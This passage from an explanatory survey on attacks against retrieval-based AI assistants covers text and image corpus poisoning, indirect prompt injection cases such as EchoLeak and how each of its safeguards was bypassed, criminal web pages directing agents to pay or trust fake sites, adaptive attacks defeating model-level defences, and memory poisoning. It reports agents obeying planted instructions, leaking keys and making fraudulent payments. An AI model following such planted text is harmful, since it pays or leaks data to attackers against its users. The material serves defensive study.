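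Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions per collection, with one of the ten retrieved passages poisoned. With the small open model Mistral-7B, they could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. When the model had to write short answers to these questions, the keyword version could guarantee 38%. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. On the same short-answer task, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and 72% of the answers were correct. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

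RobustRAG's main drawback is that no single answer can draw on several passages. For example, it may take both a policy clause and an airline notice to determine whether a customer can claim for a suitcase that the airline has partly paid for. RobustRAG can group passages to reduce this problem, but then one poisoned passage corrupts the whole group's answer.

### Four architectures compared

The way an application searches and reads can greatly affect its resistance to poisoning, even without a dedicated defence. In *Architecture Matters* (May 2026), Korn tested four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions from Natural Questions. He planted one false document per question among about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Some of these documents were plainly written, and others used the rewritten version of CorruptRAG.

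An ordinary RAG system read ten passages at once. An agent could search repeatedly and reword its queries. In the debate system, MADAM-RAG, ten model instances each read one passage and debated the answer before another instance summed up. The recursive system wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages from related articles, and called the model on parts of them.

| Design | Correct without poison | Success of plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
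|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent with search | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The success rates count only questions that the system answered correctly without poison and for which it received the false document. Without this restriction, the debate system's many failures on clean questions would distort the comparison. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the clean questions, either offering several answers without choosing one or giving none. Korn's version differs from the original system and performs much worse, so this result is weak evidence about debate in general.

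The agent seems a good choice against ordinary errors such as outdated pages, since it resisted plain false passages much better than ordinary RAG, though it took a median of 11 seconds per question instead of 6.4. It still failed on nearly half the questions against CorruptRAG. It repeated the attacker's language about outdated sources or the latest data in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. Looking for more evidence evidently didn't stop it from adopting the attacker's explanation of why the evidence disagreed.

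The recursive system did best but needed a median of 79.5 seconds. It also had about 260 times as many passages as ordinary RAG, so Korn can't separate the benefit of the recursive method from that of having more true text. But more text can't fully explain the advantage over ordinary RAG, because the recursive system encountered the plain false passage more often (in about 94.5% of cases, compared with 61.5%) and was still misled less often.

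These results come from a single independent researcher, who tested one model on one collection of short factual questions. Korn kept only questions for which the ten top-ranked passages included a correct document, and GPT-5-mini may have known many of the answers from training. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample. The attacker didn't adapt the false documents to any of the designs. An attacker who knew that the insurer used a debate system could write a passage meant to win a debate, so the rates for the more resistant designs are probably too favourable.

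### Keeping documents away from the decision

An application can also restrict what each component reads. One model instance might read the retrieved passages and fill in a short form with the amount of the excess and the document it came from. Another, which can issue payments, would receive the form and the customer's policy record but not the passages, so a planted story about a revised policy wouldn't reach it.

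Korn's debate system offers indirect evidence for the idea, because the instance that wrote the final answer worked from the other instances' arguments. None of the system's 14 plainly wrong answers under CorruptRAG repeated the attacker's language. When both kinds of false document reached the system, CorruptRAG did no better than a plain false passage, within the margin of error, but each succeeded about half the time. Separation may remove the persuasive wording, but it still passes on the false figure. If the excess is wrongly entered on the form as $0, the paying component needs another source, such as the policy record, to find the mistake.

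### Tracing poison after an incident

A customer might complain that the assistant promised her a full refund but the insurer deducted $100. If the insurer logged her question, the retrieved passages and the answer, it can rerun the question, leaving out one passage at a time. A passage is suspect if removing it changes the answer. If either of two planted passages is enough to produce the false answer, removing only one will not change it, so the insurer may also have to remove passages in groups. It can then search the corpus for texts similar to any suspect passage and for other documents from the same contributor.

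RAGForensics and RAGOrigin are among the systems built for this task. Both produced false alarms when tested, and a false alarm could lead the insurer to delete a genuine clause. Their test poison also had the weakness that Kumar and Sahaym found in the filter benchmarks. In RAGOrigin's released data, all 500 poisoned texts contained the target question and none of the 9,500 genuine ones did. A plain text search would have separated them, so success on that data doesn't show that the method would find a doctored copy of a policy clause.

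Tracing also depends on someone noticing the error. The customer in this example had a deduction to complain about, but a customer whose question retrieves a blocker document gets no false answer to report.

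## Poisoned images in multimodal retrieval

Pictures in a corpus can mislead the claims assistant too. Suppose the insurer keeps an archive of damage photographs from past claims, each with a note about the damage and the decision. When the customer uploads her photograph of the cracked suitcase, the assistant retrieves similar cases to judge whether the crack came from rough handling, which the policy covers, or from wear, which it doesn't. As with text, a planted item must rank among the top results and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. With images, the attacker can alter pixels as well as words.

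### How a question finds a picture

In one common design, each item in the corpus is an image paired with text, as in the insurer's archive. Some applications compare the combination of the customer's photograph and question with each stored pair. Others compare a typed question with the stored images alone, or with captions that a model wrote for them.

In the other common design, each item is a screenshot of a document page. These systems skip text extraction because it often loses a PDF's charts and tables. They embed the screenshots, and a multimodal model reads the ones that the retriever returns.

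A typed question can find a picture directly if both have embeddings in the same space. CLIP, a widely used model, has one encoder for text and one for images, and its training brings each image close to its own caption. The retriever scores a picture X for a question q by

similarity(q, X) = cos( f_text(q), f_image(X) )

where f_text and f_image are the two encoders. An attacker who has their weights can optimise the pixels of an unrelated picture, as for a jailbreak, but with the goal of raising this score:

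maximise over δ: Σᵢ cos( f_text(Qᵢ), f_image(X + δ) )

As before, δ is a small change to the colour values. If the sum contains one question, the retriever returns the picture for that question. If it contains many different questions, the retriever may return the picture for nearly any question, including some the attacker never tried.

A gap in CLIP's embedding space makes image poisoning easier. Questions and images form separate clusters, so even the right image lies some distance from its question. Suppose the right images score about 0.3 for similarity to their questions. An image altered so that its embedding moves into the question cluster might score 0.5 for every question, and would then always rank first.

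### Attacks on image-text pairs

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on single questions with attacks on all questions. The test system used CLIP to search images with typed questions. LLaVA or Qwen-VL-Chat, two small open models, then reranked the results and wrote the answer.

To attack a single question, the attacker used a language model to write a false answer and a caption, and an image generator to draw a matching picture. For a question about the colour of a celebrity's black dress, the planted picture showed a white one. An attacker with no access to the system got the false answer up to 46.4% of the time on MultimodalQA, a public set of questions. When the attacker had the retriever's weights and used them to optimise the picture, the picture ranked first for 88.8% of questions and produced the false answer for 56.8%. On WebQA, another public set, the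 false answer appeared at most 23.0% of the time. The model received two pictures per WebQA question, so it could see a genuine picture as well as the planted one.

The attack on all questions starts from random noise. When the attacker had only the retriever's weights, five planted images reduced accuracy on MultimodalQA from 59.2% to 8.8%. When the attacker also had the weights of the reranker and the answering model, a single image reduced accuracy from 22.7% to 0% in one test on WebQA. The single image did much less damage when the reranker and answering model were different from the ones the image was optimized against. In one such test on MultimodalQA, accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%.

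False captions alone had no effect on accuracy, which stayed near 60% whether Ha and colleagues attached them to blank pictures, unrelated pictures or the genuine picture. The retriever compared questions with images, so it never returned the blank or unrelated ones. The genuine picture with a false caption often displaced the original item, but it still gave the model the right image. This result depends on the answer being visible in the picture. In the insurer's archive, the decision on a claim appears only in the note, so a false note under a genuine photograph could do real damage.

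Text matters more in the systems tested in *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), where the user sends a photograph with a question and the retriever compares both with each stored image-text pair. The attacker knows the photograph and the question in advance. In the simpler version of the attack, the planted pair combines the same photograph with a text containing the question and a false description. This requires no knowledge of the corpus, the retriever or the model. Liu and colleagues planted five such pairs for each of 50 questions in a corpus of 481,782 pairs. The false answer appeared 98% of the time on average across eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The retriever returned three pairs per question, so the planted ones filled every place.

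A reviewer might notice a picture of the White House paired with text about Buckingham Palace, so a second version of the attack uses an image generator to draw a picture that fits the false text. The attacker then optimises the picture to bring the pair close to the user's query, which requires access to the retriever's weights. This version succeeded 90% of the time on average. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 94% on the main retriever, a tuned version of CLIP, and 86% and 76% on two related retrievers.

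Attackers seldom know which photograph a stranger will upload, but in insurance fraud the attacker may be the customer who uploads it. If the archive stores customers' descriptions, she could file a small claim with a photograph of a worn, cracked suitcase and a description that presents such cracks as accepted handling damage. She could then submit the same photograph with a larger claim so that the system retrieves that description.

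### A single poisoned page

Policy documents stored as page images present a different target, because the planted item has no separate text to help it. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, added one altered page to a collection of 1,000. They tested CLIP and two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, with three small open models to write the answers. The table shows how often the planted page ranked first:

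| Retriever | One chosen question, attacker has all the weights | One chosen question, page drawn by Gemini | All questions, attacker has all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90% to 98% |
| ColPali | 40% to 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GME | 60% to 80% | 100% | 0% |

Each result for one question with full access comes from five runs, so 60% means three successes. In the attack on all questions, the page was meant to make the model refuse to answer. The attack worked almost perfectly with CLIP, but ColPali and GME never ranked the page first and returned it among the top five for at most 19% of questions.

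The newer retrievers have little or no gap between questions and pages, which removes the shortcut that the attack exploits. ColPali's scoring also helps because it compares each part of a question with the best-matching part of the page. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with an average, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 25%. An insurer that still searches pages with CLIP could therefore reduce its risk considerably by switching to a newer retriever, though an attack on a single question might still work.

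Gemini's pages contained visible text about the question, so they ranked well even though the attacker had no access to the system. However, the answers they led to were hardly closer to the attacker's answer than those from failed attacks. GPT-5's pages ranked first less often but changed the answers more.

### Unknown retrievers

Findings seem to conflict on whether pictures optimised for one retriever also work against others. Ha and colleagues tested pictures optimised for CLIP on OpenCLIP and SigLIP, and the attacks on single questions still roughly halved both accuracy and the retrieval of genuine items. In experiments by Shereen and colleagues, pages optimised on other models never reached the top five results.

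The difference probably comes from the starting picture. Ha and colleagues began with a picture that already looked relevant, such as a celebrity in a white dress, and such pictures worked on OpenCLIP even without optimisation. Shereen and colleagues began with a page irrelevant to every question, so their attack relied entirely on pixel changes. Ha and colleagues' attack on all questions, which started from noise, also transferred less well than their attacks on single questions. The visible content therefore seems to account for most of the transfer to an unknown retriever.

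Keeping the retriever's identity secret should therefore help the insurer against an unrelated picture with hidden changes, but much less against one that looks like a real match. An attacker can also guess the retriever more easily if the insurer uses a popular open model. Shereen and colleagues optimised one page on several retrievers at once. When the target was among them, the page ranked first in every run on CLIP and 40% of the time on ColPali, but never on GME.

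### False evidence in the picture itself

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that edits a visible detail in a genuine picture, without hidden pixel changes or false text. A model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and a check confirms that the result supports the attacker's false answer. The attacker needs to know the question and find a suitable picture, but has no access to the system and writes no caption.

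Suppose the insurer keeps reference photographs of suitcase models so that the assistant can recognise cheap copies. An attacker could edit a photograph to make the metal corners of a genuine case look like plastic. An automatic caption would probably still correctly describe a blue hard-shell suitcase. The false detail matters only when somebody asks about the corners and the model examines that part of the picture.

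This is why defences that inspect text miss most of these pictures. Liang and colleagues generated captions for 180 poisoned images and put them through a jailbreak detector and a web-based fact-check, which together blocked 22.78% of the images. The same checks blocked every item from PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that puts its instructions in words. A detector for forged images blocked only 3.89% of the 180 images.

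The attack worked with both caption search and shared embeddings. The tests used nine captioning models, three image retrievers (including CLIP and SigLIP) and six answering models (including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4). In collections of 30,000 images, the false answer appeared 40.16% to 65.40% of the time. These rates count only pictures that had passed the attackers' own check. About 73% passed on the first try, so counting the failed edits would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%, although an attacker could try again. The collections also consisted of general photographs, so a planted picture of a rare bird probably competed with few similar images.

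The answering models often gave the answer shown in the picture instead of the one they had learned in training. Even when a model could answer a question correctly without retrieval, the poisoned picture led it to give the false answer 62.4% of the time on average. Edits to colour succeeded 86.9% of the time once the model had the picture, compared with 58.0% for edits to the number of objects.

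### Medical images

In medicine, an attacker would rarely know which scan a doctor will submit. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore assume that the attacker knows only roughly what the corpus contains, perhaps from earlier use of the system. Chest X-rays resemble each other so closely that a planted one competes with many genuine ones to be retrieved for any query. The attack sorts sample images into 40 clusters and optimises one image towards the centre of each, so that the 40 planted images, less than 1% of the corpus, cover most of the likely queries. One version needs the image encoder's weights, while another estimates the right pixel changes from the encoder's responses to many small variations.

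The accompanying reports contain subtle errors because a model with medical knowledge might correct obvious ones. A rewritten report may describe an acute condition as chronic, replace one disease with another that looks similar on a scan, or postpone an immediate follow-up by six months. Doctors can disagree about such judgments, so the false version remains plausible.

Yang and colleagues tested true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions, report writing and image classification on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. They used five answering models, including GPT-5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med, and three retrievers, CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP. With CLIP as the retriever, GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 89.64% to 77.88% on IU-XRay, one of the X-ray collections, but stayed above the 67.36% it achieved without retrieval.

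On MIMIC, the other X-ray collection, accuracy fell only from 37.84% to 36.78%. Accuracy there was already so low before the attack that the small drop is weak evidence of the attack's strength. The figures before poisoning are also averages over several retrievers, so part of each drop may come from the choice of retriever. Average accuracy also does not distinguish a harmless mistake from a missed emergency.

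### What the defences achieve

Changing how the system searches can keep some planted pairs out, but it may also lose the genuine ones. Liu and colleagues tried three alternatives to searching with the photograph and question together, on only 20 questions:

| Search method | Success when the attacker copies the user's photograph | Success of an optimised picture | Correct answers without an attack |
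|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question together | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Photograph only | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Question only | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Separate searches, results merged | 85% | 65% | 60% |

None of the alternatives seems worth its drawbacks. Liu and colleagues also ran every image through a model that removes small pixel changes. In a test on another collection, this cut the success rate of optimised pictures by 66 percentage points but hardly affected that of copied photographs, which have no such changes to remove. It also reduced accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack.

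Detectors did little better. Ha and colleagues' detector combined signs of odd text and altered pixels, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items. It caught between 3.2% and 10.4% of planted items, so for some attacks it was no better than flagging items at random. A check for images that don't match their captions caught none, because the attackers had made the two match.

Using a second model to judge the answer and the retrieved pages looked more promising. Shereen and colleagues tried three judges, and two detected nearly all the attacks. When the attacker also optimised the page against a particular judge, that judge usually approved it, but the others still detected the attack. The insurer might benefit from using a judge that outsiders can't identify. Retrieving five pages instead of one defeated a page designed for single-page retrieval, but an adapted attack regained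 some of its effectiveness against CLIP.

Having the model judge each retrieved case separately and then vote should also limit the effect of one planted picture. Shereen and colleagues expect such methods to detect their single page easily, though they didn't test this. Cracked suitcases are common enough for the insurer's archive to supply several independent cases, preferably from different customers. If a rare suitcase has only one reference photograph, the insurer would do better to get the picture directly from the manufacturer.

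To catch a customer who reuses her own photograph, the insurer can compare each new upload with the archive. Liu and colleagues removed files with identical fingerprints, which cut the success rate of copied photographs from 98% to 54%. The rate did not fall further because one of the five copies remained. Changing a single pixel would change the fingerprint, so the insurer's comparison would also need to recognise near-copies. A match would be useful even without poisoning, because honest customers rarely claim twice for the same damage.

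## Hidden instructions in retrieved content

A planted item can give the claims assistant an order as well as a false fact, like the hidden sentence on a hotel's web page that tells it to send refunds to an attacker's bank account. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker has to get an item retrieved, as in corpus poisoning, and then make the model break its rules, as in a jailbreak. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term to Kai Greshake and his colleagues. Ramakrishna, Majmudar and colleagues, in *LLM-PIEval*, consider the indirect form a serious risk because the user may not know that an attack is under way.

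Some defences against false passages don't fully protect against hidden instructions. Fact-checking the corpus won't remove instructions, because they are neither true nor false. Having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote can protect the final answer, but if the model can call tools while it reads, a single passage can trigger a payment before the vote.

Planted text can also read like an ordinary procedure instead of an order. *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*, a forum post, describes documents that set out an internal procedure in which one step sends data to an outsider. Many of the 30 models carried out the procedure and sent secret keys to the attacker, although no user had asked for it. The insurer's corpus is full of real procedures that the assistant is supposed to follow, so a filter that looks for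 suspicious commands would have little basis for flagging a planted one.

### From a planted sentence to an action

The attack has four stages, and each has to succeed:

P(harm) = P(planted) · P(retrieved | planted) · P(followed | retrieved) · P(carried out | followed)

Suppose the hidden sentence is already on the hotel's page, the assistant reads that page in 40% of claims involving the hotel, the model follows the sentence in 2% of those cases, and the payment software accepts half of the resulting calls. The chance of a wrong payment is 0.4% for each claim involving the hotel. If the payment software rejected every unknown account, the chance would be zero, no matter how often the model followed the sentence.

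Attackers can easily plant instructions wherever outsiders can write. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests agents in production-like conditions through five such channels: email, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats. Attackers can also use parts of a web response that browsers don't display. According to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), researchers found 15,387 planted instructions in large web scans, just over half of them in HTTP headers, the technical data a server sends alongside a page. Instructions in headers can affect an agent only if its software passes the headers to the model.

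After an application retrieves text, the model has to infer who wrote it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers increasingly write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The last stage is an action with effects outside the conversation, such as a tool call that makes a payment or sends an email. If the attacker only wants data, a link can be enough, even when the assistant has no tools. When a browser displays an answer that contains a picture from another website, it requests the picture from that site, and the address can include extra text. If the model has put a customer's policy number in the address, the browser sends the number to whoever runs the site.

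### Instructions inside images

Instructions can also be hidden in an image, such as small print in a scanned receipt. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to work by the security team at Brave, a browser company, which hid instructions in screenshots so that people couldn't see them. The team found that Comet and other browsers with AI assistants were vulnerable.

An attacker with a model's weights can do without visible words and optimise the pixels, as in an image jailbreak. The target answer y then becomes a tool call a. Because someone else writes the message that accompanies the picture, the attacker has to find a change δ that works across many likely messages u₁ to uₙ:

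minimise over δ: −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(a | X + δ, uᵢ)

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is harder than jailbreaking a model by supplying both the picture and the message, as a customer can when she uploads a doctored receipt.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings that June. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

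An outsider only had to send an employee an email. The employee didn't need to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in it and put confidential details into a link. The attack could expose anything Copilot could fetch for that employee, including emails, stored files, Teams messages and the earlier conversation.

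Several safeguards stood in the way, and Aim got past all of them:

| Safeguard | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Recognise instructions aimed at an AI system and block them | Aim worded the email as if for a human reader |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | It missed some ways of writing a link |
| Browser rule on images | Load pictures only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service could pass the request on to an outside site |

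Only the classifier tried to judge what the text meant. The other two were ordinary software controls with gaps, and closing either gap would have stopped data from leaving by this route even if the model had followed the hidden instructions completely. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, so customers had nothing to install. The fix closed the route Aim had found, but Copilot still had to read outsiders' emails and employees' files in the same context.

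EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, with no known theft. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Outsiders can't fully check this because Microsoft holds the relevant records.

### Demonstrations and criminal use in 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was genuine. Any other extension installed in the browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who let the assistant act without asking.

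This attack needs no hidden text. The model receives what looks like a request from its own user, so training it to distrust web pages wouldn't help. An ordinary check on the click would. The attacker must first get a hostile extension onto the victim's computer. Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory, which lets hostile content persist into later sessions. Researchers carried out both attacks as demonstrations.

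*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines to make agents more likely to find their pages, and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. In one, they posed as the publishers of a programming library and directed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, they imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

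Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. The insurer could similarly give its assistant a verified list of hotels and airlines. Mascellino reports no victims of either campaign.

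Evidence that people plant hidden instructions in web pages is much stronger than evidence that those instructions cause losses. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found planted instructions on live websites. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. Underhill (2026) adds in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

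A planted instruction may also have no effect. *Prompt Injection Experiment*, a small live trial, put three kinds of instruction on a web page and logged 48 outside requests. Eleven gave a partial sign that a visiting program had acted on an instruction, and none gave full confirmation. Many visitors were crawlers that collect pages for search engines or AI companies. These crawlers may follow any address they find, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that work for a user.

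### What the Gray Swan figures measure

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker gives the most current comparison of models. Gray Swan (2026) describes its benchmark as a measure of how AI systems respond to malicious instructions in external content. Press accounts of the launch in December 2026 put the chance of a compromise at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. iAfrica reports this as the chance within 15 attacks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies 15 different attacks. The tracker's figures for chemical and biological misuse, by contrast, are for a single attempt.

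An earlier comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), also counts 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
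| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

The July test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By December, Gray Swan was publishing results for version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the small difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon may not be meaningful. Differences between models within each list are more informative. In the July list, attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

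If an attacker could repeat the test with fresh and independent attacks, the chance of at least one success in n sets of 15 against Gemini 4 Argon would be

1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

| Sets of 15 | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 150 | 21% |
| 30 | 450 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 90% |

The implied success rate per attempt is about 0.16%. Anyone who took 2.3% as the rate per attempt would expect an even chance of success after 30 attempts instead of 450. For Nemotron, the same calculation gives about 17% per attempt.

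Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The likely reason for the difference is that the model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios but fails quickly in others. The table above therefore probably overstates how often a long series of attempts against a single target would succeed.

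When counting attempts, the insurer should also consider whether the attack changes each time. Every claim that leads the assistant to a popular hotel's page exposes it to the same hidden sentence. To try fifteen different attacks, the attacker would have to keep rewriting the page, whereas a customer who tests receipts on her own claims can vary them as she likes and see what happens.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people invented attacks as they went, making 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and each model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 is far below the 4.7% on the older benchmark, which used attacks already known to be strong. The competition also tested whether attackers could take over an agent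 without the user noticing, which is harder than a takeover alone (Dziemian, 2026).

Some attacks from the competition worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An attacker can therefore develop a text on another model and plant it in a page that the insurer's assistant reads. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan contest transferred between models.

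Models can do much worse in tests built around office work. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) ran eight leading models as company agents through 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal's employer, Alice, sells AI safety services. Gray Swan also sells AI security, though it says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings. The choice of scenarios is more likely than commercial interest to explain the gap, because an instruction that fits an agent's ordinary duties is harder to recognise than one that interrupts them.

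Developers' own reports are hard to compare. VentureBeat examined what four companies had published by June 2026. Anthropic reported how much more often attacks succeed with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of connection, Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google's reports for Gemini 3 contained no injection test.

### Model-level defences under adaptive attack

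Developers can try to make the model itself ignore embedded commands, or put a detector in front of it. Most of these defences performed well when their inventors tested them on existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

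The simplest of these methods is to mark untrusted text. Spotlighting changes retrieved text visibly, for instance by putting an unusual symbol between the words, and adds a system instruction never to obey text marked this way. The model can then recognise the hotel's sentence as data, but it may still obey it. Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting more than 95% of the time. Zverev and colleagues mark data more strongly by rotating the embeddings of its tokens, but they tested this on a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

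A developer can instead train the model to disregard commands in data. The training examples pair a context x that contains a planted instruction with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the instruction. Training then widens the gap

log P(y_task | x) − log P(y_planted | x)

Training on preferences of this kind taught Meta SecAlign, an open model, to resist prompt injection. Attackers look for text unlike the training examples, as they do when trying to get past a model's refusals. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time.

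An AI system can now do part of that search. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly modify and test existing attack algorithms such as GCG. The resulting algorithms succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 56% for the best earlier method. The researchers optimised the attacks on other models, so they didn't need the target's weights. With this approach, an adaptive attack requires less human expertise, although someone still has to supply the computation and a way to score results.

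Google's experience with Gemini is another reason not to rely on training alone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tests the model and its defences against planted instructions. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far, but that compares it only with Google's own earlier models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models.

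Detectors scan retrieved text before it reaches the main model and block anything that looks like an injected command. As with altered photographs, an attacker can search for an input that gets past the detector and still makes the model follow the injected command. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

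Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text, and MELON blocks it. Attackers who didn't know about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who did succeeded 95% of the time. Attackers who know about it could, for example, make an instruction depend on the user's request, so that the tool calls in the two runs don't match.

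The adaptive attackers could try many versions, see the results and, in some tests, use the model's internal values, which someone who doctors a hotel page may not be able to do. The rates above 90% therefore apply to a determined attacker with good access, and the near-zero rates apply to one who only copies old attacks. But more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in a contest that Nasr and colleagues organised, and together they succeeded in every scenario. NIST, the US standards institute, also concluded from its own experiments that tests need to be adaptive.

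Layered safeguards still help. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 in a browser, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without added safeguards, according to The Space Lab. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic also scanned the content the model read for injections and had a separate classifier review risky actions. If those scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic also built the safeguards it tested.

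Reviewing actions seems more useful to the insurer than detecting hidden instructions. A detector has to recognise a hidden instruction in any wording, language or picture, whereas a payment check can compare the destination account with the hotel's verified one. If that comparison is a fixed rule in the payment software, an attacker can't override it with hidden instructions.

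## Poisoned memory in agents

A hidden instruction normally stops working once the page containing it leaves the context. But if an agent saves it to long-term memory, the instruction can return in later sessions without further effort by the attacker.

Suppose a frequent traveller sends the claims assistant a confirmation email from a booking site. A hidden line in the email says she wants all future refunds paid to the booking site's account, and the assistant saves this as one of her preferences. When she claims for a lost bag in March and a cancelled flight in June, the assistant reads the saved preference each time and may send her money to that account.

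### How agents write and read memories

An agent's long-term memory is stored outside the model. An entry can be a fact about the user, a record of how a past task went, or a procedure for the agent to follow.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can enter an agent's memory store. The agent can follow an instruction in a message to remember something. It can also follow system instructions to save whatever seems relevant, which leaves the choice to the model. When the context fills up or the session ends, the model can summarize the session and save the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

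Agents write memories from a context that mixes the user's words with emails, web pages and tool results, and they typically store those memories without checking them. Summarizing also removes clues about where information came from. For example, "The customer wants refunds paid to the booking site" reads the same whether the claim came from the customer or the booking site.

Agents differ in how they read their memories. OpenClaw, a widely used open agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES, another open agent, loads its saved memory, including any poisoned entries, into the system instructions at the start of every session.

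### Three stages and many sessions

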